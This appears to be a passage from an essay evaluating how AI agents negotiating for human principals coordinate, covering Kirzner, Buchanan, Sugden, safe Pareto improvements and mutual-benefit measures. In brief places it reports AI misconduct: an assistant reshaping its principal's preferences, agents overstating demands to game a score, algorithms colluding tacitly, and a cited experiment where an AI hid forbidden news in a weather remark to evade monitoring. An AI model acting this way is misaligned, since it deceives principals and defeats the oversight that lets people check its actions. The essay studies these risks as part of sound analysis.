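The economists Daniel Klein and Jason Briggeman accept much of this, but in *Israel Kirzner on Coordination and Discovery* (Klein and Briggeman, 2008) they object to Kirzner's view that voluntary, profitable activity always improves coordination. They blame the influence of his teacher Ludwig von Mises, who thought that economists could deduce truths with certainty from axioms about human action. They argue that Kirzner's main claims would survive without "always", in the weaker form that voluntary, profitable activity usually improves coordination and government intervention usually worsens it.

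Kirzner replied in 2010 that their criticisms rested on misunderstandings and left no room for a purely economic judgement of what is good. In the passages Boettke and D'Amico quote, he says that modern Austrian economics takes from Mises and Hayek their insights into the market process, not a deductive method. He also wants the analysis to be objective so that, if economists show that a free society has economic advantages, the public cannot dismiss the demonstration as a product of the economists' ideology.

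Boettke and D'Amico defend Kirzner by limiting the conditions under which his claim applies. They borrow from the economist Axel Leijonhufvud the idea of a "corridor" within which a market corrects its own errors. Outside it, in an economic crisis, nobody can rely on such corrections. Kirzner takes the law, its enforcement, the monetary system and basic morality as given, and describes what entrepreneurs do within that framework. Even there, Boettke and D'Amico say, some people's plans will fail while others succeed unexpectedly. Kirzner's claim is about the direction of change, toward prices and profits that reflect people's tastes, the available technology and the scarcity of resources.

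This makes the claim easier to defend but harder to test. If a profitable deal leaves plans less coordinated, a defender can say that the market had left the corridor, or that the correction has yet to arrive. Testing the claim would require stating in advance where the corridor ends and how long a correction may take. Otherwise, "always tends to" means little more than the "usually" that Klein and Briggeman recommend.

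The disagreement had narrowed by the time of Klein's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2011). Klein writes there that his paper with Briggeman affirmed Kirzner's central claims with only two alterations. One is to stop asserting that the claims hold without exception, and the other concerns what "coordination" means.

### Mutual fit and a pleasing whole

Klein and Orsborn, in *Coordination in the History of Economics*, distinguish two meanings of "coordination". In mutual coordination, people's actions mesh, with each person doing what is best for them given what the others are doing, as when drivers in Japan keep to the left. Concatenate coordination is the pleasing arrangement of a whole chain of activities, as an onlooker sees it. An interior designer coordinates colours in this sense. The work of the many strangers who produce a woollen coat is also coordinated in this sense, although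 none of them is trying to arrange the whole.

In their example, two drivers get 1 each if both drive on the left, 2 each if both drive on the right, and nothing if they choose different sides. The drivers' actions mesh equally well under either convention, but the onlooker is more pleased when both drive on the right. Better mutual coordination can also make the whole worse, as when firms collude.

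Kirzner's test differs from both meanings. If the drivers could change sides together at no cost, both would gain, so driving on the left fails his test for the same reason that W does. The evaluator can see this from the drivers' own rankings, without asking which arrangement an onlooker would find more pleasing.

Collusion causes him more trouble. Suppose that two sellers' agents keep the price of a part at $12, although it costs $6 to make. A customer who would pay $9 goes without, even though she and a seller would both gain from a deal at, say, $8. The sellers know about this deal but refuse it to protect their price, and it is unclear whether a criterion built around ignorance should count the refusal as a failure of coordination. Customers who pay $12 instead of $8 lose $4 to the sellers. The test gives no grounds for objecting to this loss, because every way of undoing it would hurt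 the sellers.

Klein and Orsborn think the concatenate meaning of "coordination" is also the older one. They searched five leading economics journals and found that it prevailed until 1960, but that the mutual meaning had overtaken it by 2001, after Thomas Schelling and others applied game theory to problems of mutual coordination. In the 1930s, Hayek and his colleagues at the London School of Economics used the word for the pattern of a whole economy that nobody directs. Klein and Orsborn therefore urge Hayek's admirers not to follow Kirzner on coordination.

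Klein and Orsborn prefer the concatenate meaning partly because it is open-ended. People can discuss whether a piece of music is good without a formula for musical excellence, and the discussion may change what they listen for. Klein and Orsborn would like people to discuss whether social arrangements are good in the same way, whereas talk of "efficiency" suggests that someone has already decided what to maximise.

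That openness brings back the weighing that Kirzner set out to avoid, because an onlooker who finds Y more pleasing than X has in effect decided that Ana's gain matters more than Ben's loss. In *Coordination*, a response to a book by Klein, Stein (2014) complains that mixing description with moral judgement leaves the moral standard underspecified. If two developers both claimed that their agents produced the more pleasing pattern of trade, they could use Klein's approach to discuss the question but would have no way to settle it.

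### When a better offer upsets a plan

Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed on X, and Ben has arranged his deliveries around it. Cleo's agent then offers to rent Ana a place in Cleo's empty studio. The move would be worth $200 a month to Ana and $100 a month to Cleo. Ben would lose money, because he cannot afford the workshop's rent alone. Is coordination greater or less if Ana leaves?

Counting plans doesn't help, because two plans fit together both before and after the move. Before the move, Ana's plan fitted with Ben's, while Cleo's studio stood empty. Afterwards, Ana's plan fits with Cleo's, and Ben's fails.

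If we look for overlooked dealings, the answer depends on how much Ben loses. Suppose the three can pay one another, bargaining costs nothing, and the payments don't change what anything is worth to them.

| | Ben loses $150 a month | Ben loses $400 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | All three could gain if Ana moved and paid Ben $175 | No change would benefit all three |
| After Ana leaves without paying Ben | No change would benefit all three | All three could gain if Ben paid Ana $220 and Cleo $120 to reverse the move |
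| Effect of the move on coordination | Greater | Less |

If Ben loses $150 a month, the original arrangement rested on ignorance of a better one, and Cleo's agent has removed that ignorance. This is the kind of discovery Kirzner had in mind. But Ben is still worse off unless someone compensates him, so better coordination doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement.

If Ben loses $400, Cleo's agent has found a deal that benefits both parties to it but leaves Ana, Ben and Cleo less coordinated than before. Ricketts (2010), in *Israel Kirzner on Coordination and Discovery*, agrees with Klein and Briggeman that entrepreneurial activity does not always make plans fit together. Kirzner's defenders can reply that the process isn't over, because Ben's assistant has a reason to make a counteroffer, and once it does, Ana will stay. This requires the assistant to hear about Cleo's offer in time and have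 the authority to respond. An agent that closes the deal in seconds may leave no time for the correction on which Kirzner's defence relies.

Hayek would not have treated Ben's disappointment as a flaw in itself. He thought a market can keep most people's expectations accurate only by regularly disappointing some of them, since disappointment is how people learn that circumstances have changed. Ben made his plan assuming that Ana had nowhere better to go, which was no longer true.

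The table assumes that the three can pay one another compensation. If they cannot, no change would benefit all of them either before or after the move, whatever the size of Ben's loss. Ana and Cleo still have a deal they both want. Whether they had been "overlooking a mutually beneficial dealing" then depends on whether the dealing must benefit everyone it affects or just those who make it, which raises the question of whose consent counts.

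The starting positions also matter. If Ben has a binding contract, Ana must buy her release. She will do so if he would lose $150, but she will stay if he would lose $400. In both cases, no one ends up worse off than under X. Without a contract, Ben must accept the loss or pay her to stay.

Roy Cordato defines the criterion entirely by these rights. In *Welfare Economics and Externalities in an Open Ended Universe* (1992), he proposes judging institutions by whether they let people pursue their own ends consistently, which in his view requires clear property rights and freedom to exchange them. If Ana never promised to stay, Ben based his plan on something that didn't belong to him, and his loss isn't evidence of inefficiency. If she did promise, the institutions should enforce the contract.

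This means the evaluator doesn't have to know what Ben would pay or what anyone has overlooked, but it also makes Cordato's standard of little use for comparing agents. If two assistants have clear rights and complete freedom to trade but settle on W, they have missed X, and not because of any flaw in the institutions. A developer who wants to know which of two assistants would have found X needs something closer to Kirzner's test.

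### Whether AI agents discover anything

Austrian economists have long argued that no central planner could replace the market, and some now apply the argument to AI. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) argues that prices exist only as a result of real bidding for scarce resources, and that entrepreneurs keep changing them by testing their guesses about what people will want, so a computer could not collect prices the way it collects physical measurements. This is a reason to doubt that one AI system could set all the prices, but it does not settle what happens when millions of agents bid on behalf of different people.

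The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people who build AI, expects AI agents that serve different people to extend the coordination that Hayek described. Its essay *The Division of Judgment* describes a trial at Edge Esmeralda, a gathering in California, where 500 people each have an AI agent that proposes meetings, finds matches and makes small bargains. The essay reports no results, so for now the trial shows only that people are willing to try the idea.

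The argument for this criterion starts from how little a price conveys. Suppose frost damages a coffee grower's harvest and the price rises. Buyers far away switch to tea without needing to know why. But the grower may want to serve regular customers first and may accept less from people she trusts, and the price doesn't convey either preference. She could write this in a note, but strangers could not easily coordinate by reading one another's notes, so they have relied on prices.

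Cosmos Institute thinks agents could make the note usable. An agent can read it, approach a hundred sellers at once and make a binding offer, which used to be worthwhile only for large firms or old friends. It can find a collaborator in another country whom its principal would never have met. It can also act on the purpose behind a purchase. If somebody buys a textbook because he is changing careers, his agent might also find him a course, a mentor or a first client. In Kirzner's terms, these are all mutually beneficial dealings that people currently overlook.

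*When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies* (Mises Wire, April 2026) takes the opposite view. A buyer's agent has an objective covering budget, quality and delivery, and a seller's agent has one covering margins and capacity. The article argues that when they agree on a price, they discover nothing that their objectives did not already imply. An entrepreneur launching a new product doesn't know what it is worth, and neither do customers until they encounter it. The article holds that agents with fixed objectives cannot have an entrepreneur's alertness, and that a market of such agents is closer to central planning than to a real market.

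The claim that such agents discover nothing is too strong by Kirzner's own standard. The buyer was willing to pay $500 for the lathe and the owner was willing to sell it for $300, so they could already have made a deal, but neither knew it. Closing such gaps is Kirzner's basic example of discovery. If Ana's and Ben's assistants move from W to X, they likewise find something implicit in the two rankings but unknown to both principals.

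The article has a better case when what people want is itself open to change. As Klein explains, Kirzner distinguishes between using given means to serve given ends and perceiving what the ends and means are. An assistant that can make proposals in ordinary language might come up with the partition, which an assistant limited to choosing among W, X, Y and Z could not do. But suppose Ana would love to teach evening classes in the workshop and has never thought of it. Nothing in her ranking refers to classes, so an assistant that only serves her existing ranking has no reason to suggest them. It would have to go back to her with the idea and let her decide whether to pursue it.

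Mises Wire also warns that sellers will learn to score well with the buying agent instead of improving the product. Its main evidence is online advertising, where software has long handled both buying and selling. The article cites an estimate by the company Spider Labs that advertisers lost $41.4 billion to fraud worldwide, much of it because automated traffic passed for human readers. These losses show that agents can close deals that look beneficial but aren't, though not that agents are incapable of discovery, since fraud also deceives human buyers.

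The article's other example is research in which trading algorithms learned to keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. They fitted their behaviour to one another very well, but at the expense of the people they traded with, much like the colluding firms in Klein and Orsborn's account.

The economist Lynne Kiesling takes a position between the two camps on her blog Knowledge Problem. She thinks AI agents move Hayek's problem into the relationship between agent and principal. A household's agent might buy electricity, charge the car and adjust the heating overnight. The family cannot tell it everything in advance, because people find out what they want partly by seeing what they get. They may learn how much they value a warm bedroom only after the agent has saved money by letting the room go cold.

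Kiesling and her co-authors therefore treat the person and the agent together as the market participant. In their test system for local electricity markets, thermostats, batteries and water heaters submit bids that reflect their owners' preferences, and adjust their settings to the resulting price. At any moment, these devices have the kind of fixed objectives criticized in Mises Wire. Those objectives can change over time if the owners can see what happened, object to it and change their instructions. But this is harder when owners don't understand why an agent acted as it did, and checking every decision would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

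Having more agents look for deals does not automatically make plans better coordinated. Shahidi and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. Kiesling also cites a simulated market in which congestion removed most of the benefit until the researchers introduced prices.

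Cosmos Institute raises a worry that Kirzner's criterion cannot capture. Prices help people pursue ends they have chosen themselves, whereas an agent that knows its principal well may start to choose those ends for her. A parent who always asks her agent what to teach her child may eventually have no view of her own. In the workshop example, Ben wants the evenings, so Ana's assistant could persuade her that she prefers quiet mornings. Their plans would then fit perfectly, and an evaluator who took Ana's new ranking as given would find nothing overlooked.

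## Mutual benefit as the test: consent, opportunity and safe improvements

Kirzner's test is whether there was a deal that both principals would have preferred to the one they got. A more modest test is whether each of them is better off than under the default outcome. W, X and Y pass this second test. Z fails because it leaves Ben worse off, which no gain to Ana can offset.

X and Y both pass the test, so it can't be used to choose between them. W also passes, although both principals prefer X to W, so the test doesn't address overlooked dealings. But it requires very little information. Ana and Ben each have to say only whether they prefer each timetable to no deal, not by how much or how they rank the timetables against one another.

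Their answers can depend on when someone asks. Suppose the assistants propose a lottery between X and Z. Ben's expected utility is positive as long as the chance of Z is below 2/3, so he expects to gain from a coin toss. If the result is Z, he is worse off than if he had refused. An evaluator has to decide whether the principals must have an expected gain or an actual one. Expected gains are less persuasive when they rest on conflicting forecasts, as in the bet on the rain.

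### Agreement in place of a maximum

The economist James Buchanan made agreement the test of whether a change is an improvement. Boettke (2013), in *Peter Boettke’s second comment on Brennan et al*, traces the idea to Buchanan's *Positive Economics, Welfare Economics, and Political Economy* (1959). In Buchanan's view, an economist who recommends a reform is proposing a hypothesis and tests it by seeking agreement, and the hypothesis fails if there is no consensus.

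Buchanan preferred this to calculating the best outcome because he thought costs were subjective. According to a biography at Econlib, an online economics library, he therefore considered much of welfare economics wrongheaded, including cost-benefit analysis. If Ben accepts Z, he gives up whatever he would otherwise have done in the workshop, and he is the one who can judge what that was worth. Any cost that a platform enters for him in a table is a guess, and his refusal is better evidence.

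Requiring everyone's agreement need not block most changes, because people can pay one another to agree. *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent*, gives particular attention to such compensation. In the earlier example with money, a payment from Ana could make Z better than X for both her and Ben. A platform that thinks Z is better can have Ana's assistant make Ben an offer. If he accepts, nobody needs to estimate how much worse Z is for him. If Ana won't pay any amount that Ben would accept, the platform has no agreement to support its claim that Z is the better timetable.

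Buchanan also distinguished between choosing the rules of a game and playing within them. People may all accept a rule that will sometimes go against them, as Ana and Ben might if they expected many disputes and did not know which side of each they would be on. Econlib describes his approach to politics as a search for rules that let people all gain from acting together. Someone judging a marketplace for AI agents could likewise ask whether all its users would accept its rules, instead of whether each user gains from every deal.

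Consent is hard to use as a test because most people never agreed to the rules they live under, as Essential Scholars (2023) points out in an introduction to Buchanan's work. An evaluator can ask what they would have agreed to, but predicting their answers requires knowing their preferences, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

Delegation complicates consent because the agent accepts the deal on its principal's behalf. The agents in Anthropic's book market often misjudged their principals' tastes, and an agent that does so could easily accept a swap its principal would have turned down. To count a deal as agreed, an evaluator needs to know that the principal authorized the agent to make this kind of decision and that refusing was a real option.

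### Opportunity for people who change their minds

Asking Ana whether she prefers X to no deal assumes that she has a steady answer. She may welcome early mornings when she is rested and hate them when she is tired. The economist Robert Sugden developed a criterion for people whose preferences vary like this in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) and in his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He argues that having more options is in people's interest, whether or not their choices are consistent. Applied to dealings between people, the criterion is met when they are free to make any exchange that all its parties might want.

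An evaluator who follows Sugden needs to know which timetables Ana and Ben could have had with each other's consent, but not which they prefer. A platform that lets the assistants agree on W, X or Y offers more opportunity than one that allows only W and X. The criterion does not rank a platform that allows W and X against one that allows W and Y, because neither set of options contains the other.

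It can also approve of dealings that look like exploitation. Suppose Ana pays $5 to switch to evenings whenever she is tired and another $5 to switch back whenever she is rested. A scheduling service that collects both fees every week has given her every option she wanted at the time. Sugden answers that a responsible person regards all these choices as her own and does not want anyone else to decide which of them expressed her true preference.

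This answer is harder to accept when an assistant makes the choices. If Ana's assistant never tells her that Y is available, it is doubtful that she had the opportunity to choose Y, even though the platform allowed it. But the criterion does better than Kirzner's test in the case where the assistant talks Ana into liking quiet mornings. Her new preference doesn't settle the matter, because the evaluator also asks whether she could still have the evenings if she changed her mind again.

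### Improving a bargain without predicting it

The mutual-gain test compares an outcome with the default, but sometimes nobody knows what the default would be. Suppose each assistant can either insist on its principal's preferred timetable or yield. They get Y if only Ana's assistant insists, X if only Ben's does, and W if both yield. If both insist, the dispute goes to court, which ends the sharing arrangement and leaves each of them with legal costs worth 5 points.

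A mediator suggests tossing a coin to choose between X and Y. The toss is worth 6.5 to Ana and 2.5 to Ben. Both turn it down, because Ana expects Ben's assistant to give way in bargaining, which would bring her 9, and Ben expects Ana's to give way, which would bring him 4. They may then end up in court. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that asking people what they expect may not help, because each has a reason to claim that they don't intend to give way.

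A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every principal at least as well off however the original bargaining would have gone. If p stands for the agents' original bargaining strategies and f for the change, the requirement is:

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p), for every principal i and every p under consideration

Ana and Ben could satisfy it by replacing the court case with a mock hearing. The hearing also ends the arrangement, but each of them loses 1 instead of 5.

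| What the assistants do | Original result (Ana, Ben) | With the mock hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | -5, -5 | -1, -1 |
| Only Ana's insists | 9, 1 | 9, 1 |
| Only Ben's insists | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Neither principal does worse in any row, and both gain 4 in the first. So they can accept the change without agreeing on how likely each row is or what timetable would be fair.

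But the change is safe only if the assistants insist exactly as often as before, and a less harmful breakdown makes insisting less risky. The next table shows what happens in the equilibrium where the assistants choose at random between insisting and yielding.

| Arrangement | Chance of breakdown | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown costs 5 | 5.7% | 3.40 | 2.71 |
| Breakdown costs 1, but the assistants bargain as if it cost 5 | 5.7% | 3.63 | 2.94 |
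| Breakdown costs 1, and the assistants bargain accordingly | 18.2% | 3.55 | 2.33 |

In the last row, Ben is worse off than if he and Ana had kept the expensive court case. Assistants that follow the Nash product would also change their behaviour, this time switching from Y to X at Ana's expense. Y beats X by 84 to 81 when gains are measured from the court case (-5 each), but X beats Y by 25 to 20 when they are measured from the mock hearing (-1 each). So Ana and Ben must have their assistants treat the mock hearing as if it were as bad as the court case.

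*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each delegates the decision to a commission. If both commissions send an army, the resulting war is worth -3 to each country. The countries instead instruct their commissions to send only an unarmed leader, and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were worth -3. Such a clash is actually harmless and worth 1 to each country. The commissions face a choice with the same structure as before, so whenever they would have gone to war, they now both send leaders to the desert.

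This argument assumes that the delegates never choose an action that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the units and zero points of the payoffs. Both assumptions are plausible for agents that care only about the payoffs in their instructions, but less so for an agent that knows the danger is pretend and lets this affect its choices.

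An evaluator can use the same reasoning to compare two sets of rules. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends it to choices between games in general. Which rules would serve people better usually depends on which equilibrium they would reach. But sometimes the evaluator can show that the new rules lead to a better outcome however the game might go, and so can recommend them without predicting anyone's behaviour.

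### What the other side has to be able to check

Ben has to trust that Ana will accept the result of the mock hearing. He can check afterwards whether she did, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements built on commitments of this kind. He also has to trust that Ana's assistant isn't insisting more often because a breakdown is now less damaging. He can't check this from any record of the negotiation, because it depends on what her assistant would have done without the agreement.

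DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) treats this as one of the main open problems. The centre hopes that safe Pareto improvements could prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems that can bind themselves to a course of action. One of its examples is a simulated war whose result both sides honour, which has a historical precedent in single combat between champions.

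The agenda proposes two ways to make the requirement precise. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its counterpart had not taken part in the improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not take part. Suppose Ana's assistant demands 60% of the hours whether or not Ben takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that he wouldn't. The assistant satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence, because the prospect of a breakdown that does little harm has raised its demand.

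Surrogate goals might be easier to check. A principal gives its agent an additional goal, which the agent cares about slightly more than the original, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will target the additional goal. Carrying out the threat then doesn't harm the principal's real interests. DiGiovanni suggests that counterparts might only need to verify that the agent has the new goal, not work out how it would have acted in other circumstances. The order of events may matter, because an agent that already has the goal cares about the threats its demands might provoke.

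Even with perfect verification, one side may not want to take part. A safe improvement beats the original bargaining, but Ana might do better still with another instruction, such as always insisting. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which each side prefers to take part. The agents bargain as before, but if they reach an impasse, they propose improvements on it and accept one if their proposals match. In the version that DiGiovanni highlights, nobody ends up worse off than by giving in completely. Ana would have got 4 by conceding and Ben would have got 1, so after a deadlock they would get at least those amounts. The result assumes that the agents commit themselves independently and that each can check how the other's commitment would have responded to a different one. They must also believe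 that agents who refuse to take part won't bargain harder against those who do.

### Which safe improvement?

The mock hearing is one of many safe replacements for the court case. Ana could propose that the principals adopt Y if both assistants insist, and Ben could propose that they adopt X in that case. Either outcome is better than -5 for both Ana and Ben, so both proposals are safe as long as the assistants bargain as before. But choosing between the proposals means choosing between X and Y, which is what Ana and Ben were already arguing about.

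Ana could even propose Z, since Ben's -2 is better than the -5 he would get from the court case. Z fails the mutual-gain test if the evaluator measures gains relative to no deal, but passes if the baseline is the court case. The worse the breakdown would have been, the worse an outcome can be for a principal and still count as an improvement.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games, with three to nine actions per player and random payoffs, to measure how often safe improvements exist and how much players would disagree over which to choose. Improvements of Oesterheld and Conitzer's original kind existed in 6.4% of the games. In nearly all of those, both players had the same favourite improvement, so they had little to bargain over.

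A more flexible method has the players make symbolic moves, which a contract then translates into real actions and payments. This raised the share of games with a safe improvement to 46%. But in 33% of all games, only one player could gain from a safe improvement. When both could gain but preferred different improvements, the one that was best for one player gave the other, on average, only 9% of the most they could have gained.

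One of their examples is a game between two drivers who each choose whether to dare or swerve.

| Symbolic moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | -9, -9 | -6, -9 |
| Only the first dares | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

For instance, when only the second driver dares, the contract has them carry out the outcome worth 6 and 1 instead, and the first driver transfers 4 to the second. The second driver never loses but never gains, and may well ask for a share of the gain before signing. These contracts also assume that players can transfer utility to one another one for one, so they need a common currency, which the original kind does not. Random payoffs are a poor guide to how often real negotiations allow such improvements, but they show that a method that finds more improvements can also leave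 more to bargain over.

### A society of voluntary dealings

Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann want to judge a society of humans and artificial agents by whether its members deal with one another voluntarily and each prefers the result. In *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of their book that the Foresight Institute published online, they say civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence because it combines the abilities of many people and institutions. They consider it aligned with human interests because it increasingly favours dealings that leave each party better off by its own standards. They would bring many AI systems into civilisation as new participants rather than build a single powerful AI with the right values.

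They doubt that anyone could meaningfully compare the utilities of very different minds, so they have little use for a sum. They also have a practical argument for consent. If Ana announced that she would impose Z because she gains more than Ben loses, Ben would resist. He might act first, and Ana, expecting that, might try to weaken him in advance. People who can trust one another not to impose deals avoid this escalation.

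The framework doesn't depend on everyone having good intentions. Principals can select their agents, inspect them, limit their permissions, explain requests, reward cooperation and monitor the results, so that one safeguard makes up for another's weaknesses. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann acknowledge how easily monitoring can fail. In an experiment they cite, researchers forbade an AI system to reveal bad news about Microsoft but allowed it to discuss the weather. The system conveyed the news through a remark about gathering clouds, which another AI system decoded.

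Critics object that mutual benefit permits very lopsided splits. Suppose one person proposes how to divide ten tokens, and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. A split of nine to one benefits both. But if Ana's assistant knows that Ben's will accept anything above 0, it has no reason to propose X rather than Y. To make X the better proposal, Ben's assistant must be ready to refuse Y more than 5/9 of the time, because Ana's expected gain from proposing Y then falls below 4. Ben's assistant therefore has to threaten to reject a deal that benefits both people in order to get a better one for Ben. Mutual benefit may be a reasonable minimum for judging outcomes, but it is a bad idea to instruct a negotiator to accept every offer that meets it.

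A deeper objection is that a test of mutual benefit doesn't protect parties who have nothing to trade. Orangutans can do things that humans can't, yet they have no place in the human economy, and people have taken much of their forest. Humans might one day be in a similar position relative to far more capable AI systems. Suppose a company run by AI agents outbids Ana and Ben for the workshop when their lease ends. The new lease is voluntary and benefits both the landlord and the company, but Ana and Ben lose their workshop. If the company's agents keep outbidding them for other premises, Ana and Ben may end up with nowhere to work.

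Miller, Peterson and Duettmann argue that a participant that is small compared with the rest has an interest in upholding the framework, because it depends on dealing with the others. This is a good reason to prevent any participant from becoming dominant, but it doesn't show how to restrain one that already is. They point to constitutions that divide power between institutions as a model. It is unclear whether such a division could hold among agents that differ enormously in ability, and the mutual-gain test cannot be used to settle this.

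Weak parties may also consent to deals that harm them. People make predictable mistakes, and an agent that understands these mistakes can offer deals that people will accept and regret. Excluding such deals requires knowing which trades are really good for people. Working that out is much of the problem of giving an AI system the right values, a problem the proposal was meant to avoid.

### Vetoes and holdouts

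If every change needs everyone's agreement, much depends on where the parties start. Ben can block a move from X to Y, and Ana can block a move from Y to X. If payments are allowed, at the earlier rates of $50 a point for Ana and $10 for Ben, Ana would pay for a move to Z from any other outcome. The starting point then affects how much she pays but not which timetable they adopt. Ben will want at least $60 to give up X, but only $20 if there was no agreement before. Requiring everyone's agreement doesn't settle whether he deserved the stronger position, and it protects the starting point even if threats or injustice produced it.

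Payments also give people a reason to hold out. Ben might refuse $60 because he suspects that Ana would pay $400. An observer can then infer little from his refusal about whether the change would benefit him, which weakens Buchanan's use of agreement as a test. The problem gets worse with more parties. If each of 100 people independently has a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all accept is only 37%.

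Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, thinks AI agents could make bargaining among large groups practical. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In one example, a developer wants to put up an ugly building, and the developer's agent has to find a payment that every nearby homeowner would accept. Some owners may demand absurd amounts, so Krier suggests that the owners pool their agents. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that owners then do best by being honest, because overstating could prevent the deal and everyone receives the same payment.

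This isn't quite right if every owner must consent. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay up to $150,000 in total. If all three get the same price, it must be at least $30,000 each, or $90,000 in total. If the third owner claims to need $45,000, the total rises to $135,000. The developer still accepts, and she has gained $15,000 by exaggerating. Owners lose nothing by being honest if the price doesn't depend on what they report, for example if the developer offers each of them $35,000. But if the developer offers $25,000, the third owner refuses because it is below her minimum, and a project worth $90,000 more than the owners' combined minimums doesn't go ahead.

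Krier suggests two further remedies. Owners could pay a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim, so that someone who demands $10 million pays tax on $10 million. This discourages bluffing, but it also charges people who truly don't want to sell. Alternatively, a group that vetoes a project could have to reimburse the wider public for lost benefits, such as cheaper rents. To calculate that bill, someone would have to estimate the losses of thousands of strangers and set them against the owners' wish to be left alone, so the evaluator would again be weighing one party's gain against another's loss.

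Buchanan and Tullock considered how people would choose a voting rule in advance. Requiring more people to agree lowers the risk that others will impose a loss on any one of them, but it also makes decisions take more time and effort. Someone who wanted to keep the combined burden low would accept less than unanimity for many kinds of decisions. The homeowners might all agree, before any developer appears, that the consent of 80% of them will be enough as long as everyone receives the same payment. Each of them would have accepted the rule, but up to a fifth of them could still end up with a building they would have paid to prevent.

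## Measuring how far purposes are coordinated

Kirzner's test gives only a pass or a fail. W fails because Ana and Ben both prefer X, which passes. But a developer comparing two versions of an assistant also wants to know which coordinates better, and by how much. To remain non-aggregative, a measure of this must not offset one principal's loss with another's gain. Several measures seem at first to meet this condition.

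### Counting missed dealings

The most direct measure counts the outcomes that every principal would have preferred to the one their agents reached. The evaluator needs a list of the available outcomes and each principal's ranking of them. In the workshop, Ana and Ben both prefer W, X and Y to no deal, so no deal has a count of 3. W has a count of 1 because they both prefer X to it. The other timetables are Pareto-efficient, so they have a count of 0. This gives Z a perfect score even though Ben would rather have no deal. The evaluator can avoid this by first excluding outcomes that leave any principal worse off than the default.

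A change that everyone wants always improves the count by lowering it. If everyone prefers X to W, then any outcome they all prefer to X is also one they all prefer to W. W's count therefore includes every outcome in X's count, plus X itself, so it is higher.

When Ana and Ben disagree, the result depends on how the evaluator draws up the list. Suppose the evaluator adds a timetable U, worth 8 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben. Both of them prefer Y to U, so U's count is 1, the same as W's. Suppose the evaluator then splits X into seven versions that differ only in the day the floor gets swept, which neither Ana nor Ben cares about. W's count rises to 7 while U's stays at 1, so U looks far better coordinated. Splitting Y into seven versions instead would make W look better coordinated.

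Dealings can also exclude one another. If five people would each pay more for a lathe than its owner wants for it, there are five missed dealings, but the owner can sell the lathe only once. An evaluator could count only dealings that could all take place, but would then have to search through every group that might make a deal. Ten principals can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty can form over a million.

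A missed dealing is not always a failure. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness*, an online notebook entry whose author calls the idea "seriously underbaked", points out that taking part in markets is burdensome. In the standard theory, equilibrium is guaranteed only if there is a market for every good in every possible circumstance, and people would have to keep track of an enormous number of prices. The entry suggests a possible tradeoff between the burden on a central planner and the burden on everyone who trades. If so, getting the count of missed dealings as low as possible may not be worth the effort.

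The count also gives a missed gain of a few cents the same weight as one that would have saved a business. Weighting the dealings by size would fix this, but then the evaluator would need a common unit for gains to different people.

### The share of principals whose goals are met

An evaluator can also ask each principal for a goal and report the share of principals whose goals the outcome meets. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, define a goal as a set of combinations of the agents' strategies. The agents achieve the goal if their combination belongs to the set. With such goals, the evaluator doesn't need utilities or even complete rankings.

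The results then depend heavily on how ambitious the goals are. The next table shows them for two pairs of goals that Ana and Ben might state.

| Outcome | Ana wants at least X, Ben at least W | Ana wants at least Y, Ben anything better than no deal |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0% | 0% |
| W | 50% | 50% |
| X | 100% | 50% |
| Y | 50% | 100% |
| Z | 50% | 50% |

Ana and Ben rank the timetables in the same order in both columns, but the highest-scoring timetable changes from X to Y when Ana asks for more and Ben asks for less. An assistant that knows how the platform calculates the score therefore has a reason to overstate its principal's minimum. In the last column, W and X also tie, although both principals prefer X, because an improvement raises the score only if it carries someone across a threshold.

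The share of satisfied principals is a form of summed welfare. It is the average utility when each principal gets 1 if their goal is met and 0 if not. Suppose a platform with 100 principals changes its rules, so that 12 who used to miss their goals now reach them and 5 who used to reach theirs no longer do. The score rises by seven percentage points, even if the 12 gained only slightly better meeting times and the 5 lost their main customers, because every goal counts equally.

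An evaluator can avoid this by comparing which principals are satisfied instead of how many. One outcome then counts as better than another only if it meets every goal the other meets and at least one more. The evaluator doesn't have to weigh goals against each other, but can't judge the platform's new rules or any other change that leaves someone's previously met goal unmet.

### Resources that could be spared

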